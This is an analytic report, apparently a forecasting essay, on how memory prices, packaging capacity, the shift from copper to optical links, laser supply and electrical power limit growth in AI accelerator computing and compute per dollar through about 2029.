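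SK hynix also said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, as reported by 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Buyers often ask for more than they need in a shortage, but the company's long-term contracts discourage this by requiring deposits. SK hynix plans to construct new factory buildings early but install equipment only as demand appears, which makes a glut less likely and limits how far prices might fall.

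Designers can respond by using less memory per chip. A stack with eight layers of memory instead of 12 holds a third less, if each layer has the same capacity. If Rubin used eight-layer stacks, the memory in the earlier table would be enough for 28 million GPUs instead of 19 million, slightly more than packaging allows. In 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*, TrendForce expects many designers to consider this option in 2027. It says eight-layer stacks will cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, because every stack needs a base die regardless of height. An eight-layer stack would therefore cost 20% to 27% less than a 12-layer one.

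The switch allows more accelerators to be made but leaves each with less memory, so a model that no longer fits on one GPU must be spread across more of them. The loss of memory may be smaller than a third. 董, in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that SK hynix expects higher capacity per layer in the next version, HBM4E, to make up for much of the reduction.

### The record of shortage forecasts

Earlier predictions suggest how far to trust these dates. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of demand for CoWoS and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half (March 2025), according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. TSMC expected to double its capacity by the end of 2024.

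Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later. But TechPowerUp reported in October 2024 that demand still far exceeded supply. In the quarter ending March 2025, the four large chip designers used 99% of capacity.

Their share fell to 83% in the following quarter, so Liu's date was nearly right on Epoch AI's data. According to trade reports, CoWoS-S, the older version, had spare capacity, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, stayed tight. The relief did not last, and in July 2026 Wei still called capacity "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

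In its June article, TrendForce put the gap between supply and demand at around 20%, the same as the share of demand Liu said TSMC could not meet in 2023. Capacity grew roughly sevenfold in between, so demand must have grown about as much.

Capacity forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's expansion would slow to 26% in 2026, partly because it expected NVIDIA's shipments to grow more slowly. The estimates of 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month are 20% to 59% above the capacity it forecast. Forecasters underestimated demand in both cases, so they expected relief too early and too little expansion.

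In June, TrendForce forecast that the gap would narrow to about 10% by the end of 2026 and that conditions would improve further in 2027. That is possible, but a similar forecast has already failed once, so 2027 is better treated as the earliest date for lasting relief. SK hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 deserves some skepticism too, because a supplier benefits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies already spend more cash than they generate, so their orders could fall before new memory factories open.

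### What higher prices add to the cost of a chip

A price rise affects total component cost in proportion to the component's share:

increase in component cost = share × price rise

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, HBM made up 63% of component cost, packaging 15%, logic 13% and other parts 10% (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). The table applies these shares to reported price rises and to a hypothetical 50% rise in the price of HBM.

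| Price rise | Component's share | Increase in component cost |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Logic wafers, 5–10% | 13% | About 1% |
| HBM, 50% | 63% | 32% |
| HBM, 121% | 63% | 76% |

The price increases for CoWoS and wafers come from Tom's Hardware, and TSMC has not confirmed the one for CoWoS. The CoWoS increase would add even less to component cost if Epoch AI has overestimated the price of CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes $12,000 to $17,000 per wafer, whereas TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) cites about $10,000. At that price, packaging would be about 11% of component cost, and a 20% increase would add about 2% to the total.

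The 121% is TrendForce's forecast increase in the average HBM price in 2027. Part of it reflects a shift to newer, faster and more expensive types of memory, but prices for the same product also look set to rise. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* gives TrendForce's November forecast that HBM4 will go from $2.05 a gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* reports that Samsung was asking for $4 to $5, compared with about $1.50 for its HBM3E, the type used in Blackwell. SK hynix says it has finished its 2027 negotiations but has not disclosed the results.

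Rising prices for ordinary DRAM explain much of the increase. HBM contracts usually set prices a year ahead, so HBM prices did not reflect most of the recent rise in DRAM prices. By early 2026, suppliers earned more per wafer from standard server memory than from HBM, which lets them threaten to make less HBM unless customers pay more.

Under TrendForce's forecast, the memory for one Rubin GPU would cost $6,900 to $12,700 in 2027, up from about $4,700. A 20% rise in the price of CoWoS would add only about $250 per GPU, even at Epoch AI's higher wafer price.

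Rubin's faster arithmetic offsets some of this. On GB300, 288 gigabytes of HBM3E at $1.50 a gigabit costs about $230 per petaflop of dense FP4 performance. Rubin has the same amount of memory but 2.3 times the performance, so its memory costs about $135 per petaflop at 2026 prices. At 2027 prices, it would cost $200 to $360. Higher memory prices could therefore erase Rubin's saving and push the cost per petaflop above GB300's.

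How much of this reaches the buyer depends on margins. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025. Its price-performance data suggest that buyers spent at least $32 billion on NVIDIA's H100, H200, H20 and GB200 in the first quarter. Four such quarters would total $127 billion, or about $156 billion if spending grew at the 1.7-fold annual rate estimated earlier. Components would then be 33% to 41% of sales.

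The comparison is rough and makes the share look too high, because the component figure includes chips that designers built but did not sell, such as roughly 700,000 H200s in NVIDIA's inventory at the end of 2025, and the sales figure omits AMD, Google and Amazon. The rest of the price also covers research and software, so it is not all profit.

The share of a chip's price that goes to parts varies widely. Epoch AI puts the parts in NVIDIA's H200 at $3,480, or 13% of its $26,000 price. AMD spent about $3.1 billion on HBM and packaging alone in 2025, or 43% of its $7.2 billion in Instinct accelerator revenue, although some of those parts went into unsold chips. An increase in HBM prices would therefore put more pressure on AMD than on NVIDIA.

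If components make up a third of a chip's price and sellers pass on only their extra costs, a 50% rise in HBM prices would make chips about 11% more expensive and reduce performance per dollar by about 10%. A 121% rise would reduce it by about 20%. If sellers instead kept the same percentage margin, performance per dollar would fall by 24% and 43%, respectively. NVIDIA could also absorb part of the increase to protect its sales.

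A forecast of price-performance for 2027 should therefore deduct 10% to 20% for memory, and the loss could be larger if sellers protect their margins. The deduction should stay until new DRAM factories add substantial output in 2028, and shrink after that only if contract prices fall.

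## Allowing for the move from copper to optical links

Extra accelerators add useful computing only if they can exchange data fast enough. When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds part of it and passes intermediate results to the others throughout the job. Copper cables carry this traffic inside NVIDIA's racks, but copper's reach shrinks as signals get faster, so designers who want faster links or larger groups of GPUs will eventually have to switch to optics. A forecast has to allow for the cost of that switch and the chance that it comes late.

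### Why faster signals travel less far in copper

Copper weakens fast signals more than slow ones. At high frequencies, current flows only in a thin layer at the surface of a wire, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power. Because the loss in a cable grows in proportion to its length, its reach is roughly:

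reach = (B − b) / a

Here B is the largest loss the receiver can correct, b is the loss in the circuit boards and connectors at the two ends, and a is the loss per metre of cable. A faster signal raises both a and b, so doubling the speed can more than halve the reach. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives a reach of about one metre for a plain copper cable at 224 gigabits per second per lane (one signal path), and an expected reach of only tens of centimetres at 448.

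According to Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, a 200-gigabit signal loses 22 decibels just going from a processor to a socket at the edge of the same board. Less than 1% of its power arrives, and correcting the resulting distortion takes energy at both ends of the link.

This is why NVIDIA packs its GPUs so tightly. According to Kohli and Teissier, the NVL72 rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres, or about 0.6 metres each on average. Active copper cables, which have chips that restore the signal, can reach three metres but use an extra 1.1 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). They also take up as much space as plain cables, and the rack has little room left.

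### How the alternatives compare

A pluggable optical module contains a laser and usually a signal processor that cleans up the electrical signal. Linear pluggable modules leave out the signal processor and rely on the chip at the other end of the board to do more of the correction. Near-package optics puts the optical engine, which converts between electricity and light, on the board beside that chip's package. Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the engine inside the package, where the electrical path is shortest.

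The figures below are for lanes of about 200 gigabits per second. Most come from Kohli and Teissier, who rely partly on data from the laser maker Coherent and favour a type of laser it sells. The energy figure for near-package optics is inferred from its position between linear modules and CPO.

| Link | Reach | Picojoules per bit | Cost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | About 1 m | 5 | Lowest | Replace the cable assembly |
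| Pluggable module | 10 m to kilometres | 13.5 | Highest | Swap the module at the front panel |
| Linear pluggable module | Metres to kilometres | 10 | Lower, with no signal processor | Swap the module at the front panel |
| Near-package optics | Metres to kilometres | 8–10 | Few public data | Open the tray; easier if the engine has a socket |
| CPO | Up to kilometres | 8 | Fewer parts, but needs an external laser | Swap the laser; a failed engine may mean a new package |

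Cost has kept pluggable modules out of NVIDIA's scale-up links. Carrying one Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would take 36 modules of 800 gigabits per second, 18 at the GPU's end and 18 at the switches. Kohli and Teissier's prices work out at $2,800 for a conventional 800-gigabit module and $40 for a linear one, a forecast that assumes very high volumes. Large buyers probably pay far less than $2,800, but even at a hypothetical $500 per module, the links would add $18,000 to the cost of each GPU.

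### How much power the links use

A link's power draw is its energy per bit times the number of bits it carries per second. A Rubin rack has 260 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, which is about 3.6 terabytes, or 29 terabits, per second for each of its 72 GPUs. Every picojoule per bit therefore adds 29 watts per GPU. The links would draw about 430 watts per GPU at 15 picojoules per bit and about 145 watts at 5.

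The next table uses the published energies instead and compares the results with all-in power of about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

| Link | Picojoules per bit | Watts per GPU | Share of 2.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | 5 | 144 | 6% |
| CPO | 8 | 230 | 9% |
| Linear pluggable module | 10 | 288 | 12% |
| Pluggable module | 13.5 | 389 | 16% |

These totals cover traffic in both directions, and the GPU's end and the switch's end each draw about half the power. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* gives 72 watts per GPU at 5 picojoules per bit because it counts only the 14.4 terabits per second that flow one way.

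CPO uses less energy than pluggable modules, but today's versions use more than copper. The 2.5 kilowatts already includes copper links, so replacing them with CPO would add about 86 watts per GPU. A site with a fixed power supply could then run about 3% fewer GPUs, or about 9% fewer with ordinary pluggable modules. Kohli and Teissier expect CPO with their preferred lasers to need about 2 picojoules per bit, or 58 watts per GPU, but this is an extrapolation from a prototype that ran at 108 gigabits per second.

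Energy per bit will matter more as bandwidth grows. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that NVIDIA plans to raise rack bandwidth from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. Links carrying 1,000 terabytes per second would draw 40 kilowatts per rack with copper, at 5 picojoules per bit, and 64 kilowatts with CPO, at 8 picojoules per bit. By comparison, the rack design that NVIDIA and its partners published in October supports up to 250 kilowatts in total, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026).

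In the scale-out network, CPO replaces pluggable modules instead of copper, so it saves power straight away. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, and in a large cluster that traffic may cross three layers of optical links. Cutting the energy from 13.5 to 8 picojoules per bit would save:

3.2 × 3 × (13.5 − 8) ≈ 53 watts per GPU

That is about 2% of all-in power. The real saving would be smaller at first, because the network cards at the GPU end still use pluggable modules.

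### Evidence from tested systems

The best evidence from an operator comes from Meta, which has tested Broadcom's CPO switches beside pluggable modules. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that the CPO devices ran about five times as long between failures and used about 65% less power, based on about 15 million device-hours of CPO and 2 million of pluggable modules. It also reports that Meta's Drew Alduino said the company had seen no unrepairable failures in those 15 million hours. Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours.

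The power result agrees with other data. ServeTheHome notes that a pluggable module can draw 12 watts or more. At 12 watts, an 800-gigabit module uses 15 picojoules per bit. A 65% cut would leave 5.3 picojoules per bit, close to the 5.4 that Kohli and Teissier list for Broadcom's optical engine.

Vendors make similar claims about reliability. Broadcom reports no link flaps (brief interruptions of a link) in the first million device-hours, but this result comes from the same test programme that Meta describes, so it is not independent confirmation. Micas Networks, which builds switches around Broadcom's CPO chip, claims 4 million port-hours without a flap in trials with large customers, according to Converge Digest.

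These results are less informative about scale-up links, where a failure has worse consequences. Kohli and Teissier cite work by Meta and Broadcom that puts the rate of unrepairable failures below 66 per billion hours for an optical tile of 0.8 terabits per second. A Rubin rack with CPO on every NVLink connection would need 36 of these tiles per GPU, or 2,592 in total. At 66 failures per billion hours, the rack would lose a tile about every eight months. Losing one tile would reduce a GPU's bandwidth only slightly, but the owner might have to replace an expensive package to restore it.

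The true failure rate could also be higher. If each device in Meta's test was one tile, 15 million hours without such a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 200 failures per billion hours. And an accelerator's package may run hotter than a switch's.

*3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that failures inside a package spread further and are harder to repair, and that the energy needed to stabilise temperatures and tune wavelengths can cancel some of the savings. Alduino also warned that a failed CPO device might disable several ports or a whole switch. Kohli and Teissier, by contrast, claim that fewer network failures could cut the cost of training by about half. That is possible only if such failures already waste half of all training time, which is hard to believe of a well-run cluster.

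SemiAnalysis expects the speed at which operators adopt co-packaged optics (CPO) in scale-out networks to depend on reliability, total cost and suppliers' bargaining power. Bargaining power matters because a buyer of pluggable modules can choose among many suppliers, whereas a CPO switch comes with its optics built in.

### The timetable and its delays

CPO is reaching scale-out switches first. Coherent expects revenue from scale-out CPO in the second half of 2026 and from scale-up CPO starting in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *鬼故事退散…輝達光通訊夥伴CPO量產如期推進 粉碎市場傳聞*. Lumentum, the other main US supplier of lasers for data centres, expects to ship scale-up products in volume from the second half of 2027, with the first customers deploying them in 2028. Both companies sell the lasers, so they have a reason to sound confident, and they gave these dates in August after rumours that CPO would arrive several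 years late.

Customers are keeping alternatives to CPO open. According to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会：CEO称“超大功率激光器需求正远超产能”，“NPO机会完全是增量”*, Lumentum's largest CPO customer is also evaluating near-package optics for some new uses, and Lumentum expects the technology to reach the market in 2027 or 2028. IT-Online reports that in October NVIDIA and Cisco announced a new standard for pluggable modules in networks with 400-gigabit lanes. NVIDIA therefore evidently expects to use pluggable modules for at least another generation.

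NVIDIA's plans for larger scale-up domains include both copper and optical links. Its Kyber rack would hold 144 GPUs, twice as many as today's racks, and connect them through a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack with GPU trays plugged into one side and switch trays into the other. A second system, the NVL576, would use co-packaged optics (CPO) to join eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs into one domain.

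In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber was delayed by more than a year to 2028 because the midplane was too hard to manufacture. It also expected the NVL576 to be late or to ship only in small numbers, according to The News' *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. NVIDIA had reportedly dropped a fallback design, which bolted two existing racks together, after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of running it. If these reports are right, NVIDIA has no proven way to build a domain of more than 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs.

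*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), suppliers in Taiwan said a delay was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans. That seems reasonable, because NVIDIA could sell Rubin Ultra in 72-GPU racks, particularly if the chip has only two compute dies. SemiAnalysis's account of the delay is still fairly credible because it named a specific part and a cancelled product, so 2028 is the safer date to assume. The problem it describes is in copper wiring, so progress in optics would not necessarily fix it.

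### Whether there will be enough lasers

Silicon emits light very inefficiently, so most fast optical links depend on indium phosphide lasers. Lumentum said in July that its supply was about 30% below what customers needed, which means demand was about 1.4 times supply, according to James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, also called the shortage worse than the one in memory, as reported by 观点新媒体's *Lumentum CEO：磷化铟激光器供应缺口超存储产业 成AI光网络扩张瓶颈* (2026). But SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, which suggests that memory is at least as scarce. Indium phosphide supply was still tight in late November, according to Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*.

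NVIDIA invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent in March, partly to pay for new capacity. James reports that the two companies hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity. Coherent plans to make the material on six-inch wafers at a new factory in Texas, which 聯合新聞網 describes as the first of its kind for volume production. A six-inch wafer has four times the area of a three-inch wafer and 2.25 times that of a four-inch wafer, so each one yields many more lasers. Coherent had only recently broken ground by its August update, so the factory is unlikely to relieve the shortage much before 2028.

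Trade policy could make lasers scarcer. China began requiring export licences for indium phosphide in February 2025. The United States is considering a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which could shift demand to American suppliers, according to Mint's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (2026). Such a ban would increase orders at Lumentum and Coherent without adding capacity.

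Ownership of the supply may change too. Marvell agreed in November to buy Lumentum in a deal that should close in the first half of 2028. Lumentum supplies companies that would compete with the merged business, according to *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (Tom's Hardware). Marvell says it will keep supplying them.

Designers can avoid some of the shortage. Kohli and Teissier favour lasers called VCSELs, which normally use gallium arsenide instead of indium phosphide. An operator that is short of optical modules can also have more GPUs share each long link. This slows large training runs but has little effect on inference that stays within a rack. The laser shortage is therefore more likely to delay large clusters, or make them less efficient, than to leave 30% of GPUs without a connection.

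### What larger domains are worth

Larger scale-up domains help most with mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, every GPU has to exchange data with many others at each layer.

Suppose a developer spreads a model's experts evenly over 144 GPUs in two 72-GPU racks. Half of the data the GPUs exchange has to leave the rack over a network about one-ninth as fast, so the exchange takes about 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 times as long as it would if all 144 GPUs were in a single domain. If the exchange would otherwise take 5% of each training step, it now takes 22.5% of the original step time, and the whole step takes 17.5% longer.

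The gain from a larger domain depends on whether the model fits inside it. A model that already fits in a single rack gains almost nothing. If the experts were spread over 576 GPUs, moving from racks of 72 to racks of 144 would cut the share of traffic that leaves the rack only from 87.5% to 75% and shorten the exchange by 14%. Developers can also reduce the time lost to traffic between racks by keeping related experts in one rack or by computing while data is in transit.

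Whether the gain justifies the cost depends on networking's share of the total:

relative compute per dollar = u / (1 + n × c)

Here u is useful work relative to the old system, n is networking's share of system cost, and c is the proportional increase in networking cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the network between servers made up 9% to 13% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. That cost includes staff, so networking's share of hardware cost is higher, and 15% is a reasonable assumption for n.

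If optical links made networking 50% more expensive, the system would cost 7.5% more. Compute per dollar would still rise about 9% (1.175 / 1.075) for the model spread over 144 GPUs, but would fall about 7% for a model that fits in one rack. Optical scale-up links are therefore worth buying for the largest models well before they are for all models.

### How long copper can last

Copper may well be enough inside the rack for several more years. Alduino called it the "gold standard" for cost and maturity, Converge Digest reports. He said it approaches its practical limits beyond 144 accelerators and that domains of more than 256 will probably need optics. A 72-GPU rack is well below both numbers. NVIDIA also doubled the rack's bandwidth from Blackwell to Rubin while staying with copper. Today's CPO would use about 60% more energy per bit than copper over the same distance.

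The case for copper weakens with each increase in speed. At 448 gigabits per second per lane, a reach of tens of centimetres would be too short to connect GPUs throughout a rack, so designers would have to restore the signal along the way, use more cables at lower speeds or switch to optics. NVIDIA's competitors may also switch before it does. Huawei already links 384 accelerators in one domain, and Kohli and Teissier report that both Huawei and Google plan domains of more than 9,000. 聯合新聞網 reports that AMD plans to use CPO in servers for its MI500 chip, due in the second half of 2027.

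Copper will probably remain the main link inside racks through 2027, and optical scale-up links are unlikely to have much effect on average compute per dollar before 2029, because the first deployments will be small. A forecast that keeps 72-GPU domains until then needs no deduction. One that assumed 144-GPU domains in 2027 needs a deduction of up to 15% for models like the one in the example. If such models account for a third of all computing, the average deduction is about 5%. Adding all of this to the 0% to 10% already allowed for smaller packages would count some of the loss twice, because part of that allowance also covers slower links between GPUs.

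## Allowing for limited electrical power

A finished cluster does nothing until it has electricity, so a site's power supply puts a ceiling on its computing:

computing = megawatts × performance per megawatt

When the megawatts are fixed, computing can grow only as fast as performance per megawatt. When they grow too, the two growth factors multiply.

### Four years with and without new power

If energy efficiency keeps doubling about every three years, the historical rate that Epoch AI found in 2023, a site with fixed power could do about 2.5 times (2^(4/3)) as much computing after four years.

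That rate is for 32-bit performance. Comparing two NVIDIA chips released about four years apart gives a faster rate in narrower formats. At maximum power, the H100 does about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and Rubin does about 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, a 5.4-fold gain, or 52% a year. Measured in TPP, efficiency rose only 2.7-fold, or 28% a year, which is close to the historical rate.

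New power can add much more. Epoch AI says data-centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and its *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The table shows what different growth rates would give after four years.

| Annual growth in power | Capacity after four years | Computing if efficiency doubles every three years | Computing if efficiency grows 52% a year |
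|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 GW | 2.5× | 5.4× |
| 50% | 150 GW | 13× | 27× |
| 100% | 480 GW | 40× | 86× |

The slower efficiency rate fits the sales data better. If electrical power doubled each year while efficiency grew 26%, computing power would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold. At the faster efficiency rate, it would grow by a factor of 3.

Power is unlikely to keep doubling for four more years. The last row would need 16 times the 30 gigawatts reached at the end of 2025, and those 30 gigawatts were already comparable to New York State's peak demand. In 2025 Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has taken 72% of AI computing since 2022. If it keeps that share, the worldwide total would be about 70 gigawatts, which is growth of roughly 30% a year from the end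 of 2025. Because Anthropic's figure is a minimum, 50% a year is a reasonable middle case.

Two things can keep a site from getting the full gain in efficiency. Its owner has to replace every old chip, including some that still work well. The rest of the equipment also has to improve, because Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If a new GPU needed half as much energy per operation and everything else needed as much as before, performance per megawatt would rise by only 25%:

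1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 2) = 1.25

Software can have the opposite effect, raising useful output without changing peak figures. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a gain of up to fivefold in a month on the model DeepSeek V4. Gains that fast are unlikely to continue once engineers have tuned the software for a model.

### How much power each GPU needs

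NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which gives an all-in power of:

100,000 kilowatts / 40,000 = 2.5 kilowatts per GPU

This figure assumes the site uses MaxLPS, NVIDIA's system for sharing power between racks. A conventional site reserves each rack's maximum power, even though the racks rarely all reach their maximum at once. Every few seconds, MaxLPS checks how much power each GPU is using and moves the unused allowance to others. NVIDIA claims this allows up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply.

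Without such sharing, each GPU needs a larger power allowance. NVIDIA rates a Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts in its highest power setting, or 3.15 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs. Cooling and electrical losses add about 10% in NVIDIA's example, bringing the total to about 3.5 kilowatts per GPU. A megawatt would then support 288 GPUs, and 40% more than that is about 400, the number in the reference design. Power sharing therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between 3.5 and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

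The evidence for it comes from NVIDIA's own tests of inference. When a Rubin system ran DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA cut the power it reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without losing throughput, so the same power could support 35% more racks. For GB200, the reserved power fell from 125 to 90 kilowatts. But the control software is still a developer preview, and NVIDIA says training leaves less power to share because it keeps GPU power use higher. A forecaster should use 2.5 kilowatts for inference sites and up to 3.5 for sites that mostly train models.

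Power sharing is also a one-time gain, as are most other ways to waste less electricity. In one example, NVIDIA divides a 100-megawatt supply as follows:

- 20 megawatts for cooling and other building overhead
- 10 megawatts lost within the racks
- 10 megawatts lost to failures, restarts and saving progress
- 60 megawatts for AI work

Eliminating all 40 megawatts of losses would increase computing by two-thirds. Any further increase would require better hardware or software. The 20 megawatts of overhead are about twice what NVIDIA assumes in its reference design, so an ordinary site may fit fewer GPUs than the headline figure implies.

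### Electricity's share of the cost

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a Rubin GPU costs:

2.5 × $0.08 = $0.20 per hour

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running the GPU costs $3.57 an hour in total, so electricity makes up about 6%. The share would be about 9% for a GPU that draws 3.5 kilowatts at 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. That was the average US industrial price in June 2026, according to government figures that Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites.

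Even a large rise in electricity prices would therefore have little effect on compute per dollar. Doubling the price from 8 to 16 cents would raise the total cost by 6% and reduce compute per dollar by about 5%.

A building with a working power connection costs more than the electricity. Wing VC, an investment firm, cites an average rent of $196 a month per kilowatt for large blocks of data-centre space in North America in late 2025. A Rubin GPU that used 2.3 kilowatts of that capacity would cost about $0.61 an hour to house, three times the cost of its electricity. A power shortage is likely to raise this rent more than it raises the price of electricity. If the rent rose by half, the total cost would rise by about 9%.

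These increases are small compared with the cost of having no power, so limited power affects how many accelerators can run, and when, much more than it raises the cost of each unit of computing.

### What delays new power

The United States generates enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Before a utility connects a one-gigawatt site, it has to study whether the whole grid can keep supply and demand in balance. These studies are slow, and companies make the wait longer for everyone by filing requests for sites they may never build, since each company gains by holding several places in the queue.

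Nobody knows how many of the projects queuing for grid connections will be built. NVIDIA (2026) says that more than 200 gigawatts of projects are waiting in the United States. An analyst at SemiAnalysis put requests from AI companies at roughly one terawatt, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). That is more than 30 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, so most of those requests can't become working sites this decade. The length of the queue is better evidence of delays in getting connected than of how much power is needed.

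Power equipment is also scarce. NVIDIA puts the order backlog at over $300 billion. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. A developer who orders one at the end of 2026 might not receive it until 2030 or later.

Many projects have already fallen behind. Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (2026) reported in April that analysts expected 30% to 50% of the AI data centres planned for the year to be late or cancelled. The true share could be higher, because developers planned to deliver at least 16 gigawatts by the end of 2026 but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not started by April had little chance of opening by December.

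Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical time for very large data centres at one to three years. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years and should open in late 2029 or 2030. Much of the capacity that could open before 2030 is therefore already planned.

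Developers can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site. The SemiAnalysis analyst called gas the only near-term option and counted at least 12 manufacturers with orders of more than 400 megawatts for American data centres. If each has at least that much on order, the total is at least 4.8 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.9 million Rubin GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each.

On-site power can be worth buying even at a high price. If it costs 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8 cents from the grid, and the chips run for four years, the added expense is about the same as the cost of leaving the chips idle for just under three months. A developer who expects to wait longer than that for the grid would lose less money by buying on-site power.

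Flexible demand is cheaper still. A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. If a data centre can cut its power use in the busiest hours, a utility may connect it sooner or approve a larger supply. NVIDIA is working with Emerald AI, whose software adjusts a site's power use on request. A site that cut its power by a quarter for 100 hours a year would lose only about 0.3% of its annual computing. The benefit depends on local rules, though, and a site still needs transformers and power lines.

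### Whether power or chips run out first

NVIDIA calls energy the biggest bottleneck for AI infrastructure. Wade Vinson, one of its engineers, told a 2025 conference that every future data centre would be "power-limited", according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA’s Vision for AI Factories*. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it promotes its new chips as more efficient. But independent analysts share some of the concern. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns of a severe near-term shortage in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* and argues that policy should focus on how quickly a site can get power for its chips.

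PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* covers Epoch AI's April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch thought developers could probably find the chips and the money but might not find the power. In December 2025, it argued in an essay that power is less of a bottleneck for the United States than most people think. The two positions are compatible, because finding 9 gigawatts for one machine is harder than finding it across many sites.

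Electricity's small share of the cost supports the more optimistic view. Power is still worth buying for AI companies at several times the usual price, so they can afford options that other industries would reject. Chip sales also support this view. In November 2026, Epoch AI said that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and buyers would be unlikely to compete for chips they didn't expect to be able to power. However, buyers order chips long before they install them, so a power shortage would take time to affect sales.

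A rough comparison suggests that power could become the tighter limit in 2027. Samsung and SK hynix are estimated to make enough memory that year for about 19 million Rubin GPUs. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those GPUs would need 48 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. If 72% of them went to the United States, the country would need about 34 gigawatts of new data centre capacity. That is more than twice the 16 gigawatts developers had planned there for 2026, and they were already behind on that plan.

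The memory estimate is uncertain, and some of the memory will go into other chips that may use less power per gigabyte. Still, the gap is wide enough that a forecast of total computing should estimate both how much the available chips could do and how much the available megawatts could support, then use the lower figure. With electrical power growing 50% a year and efficiency 26%, the amount of computing that power can support grows 1.9-fold a year, while the computing capacity of chips sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

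The effect on compute per dollar is much smaller. Deducting up to 5% is enough to cover more expensive electricity, as long as power is available when the chips are ready to run.

### What denser racks cost

Packing GPUs close together to suit copper links also concentrates power demand. Shein (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* that NVIDIA said a Rubin system would use about twice as much power as its predecessor. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes plans for racks that would draw more than twice as much power as that Rubin system.

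Air can't practically remove that much heat from one rack. To carry away 227 kilowatts while warming by 10 °C, air would have to flow through the rack at about 19 cubic metres per second. Water warming by the same amount would have to flow at only 5.4 litres per second. Rubin is NVIDIA's first system to use liquid cooling for every component, according to Shein.

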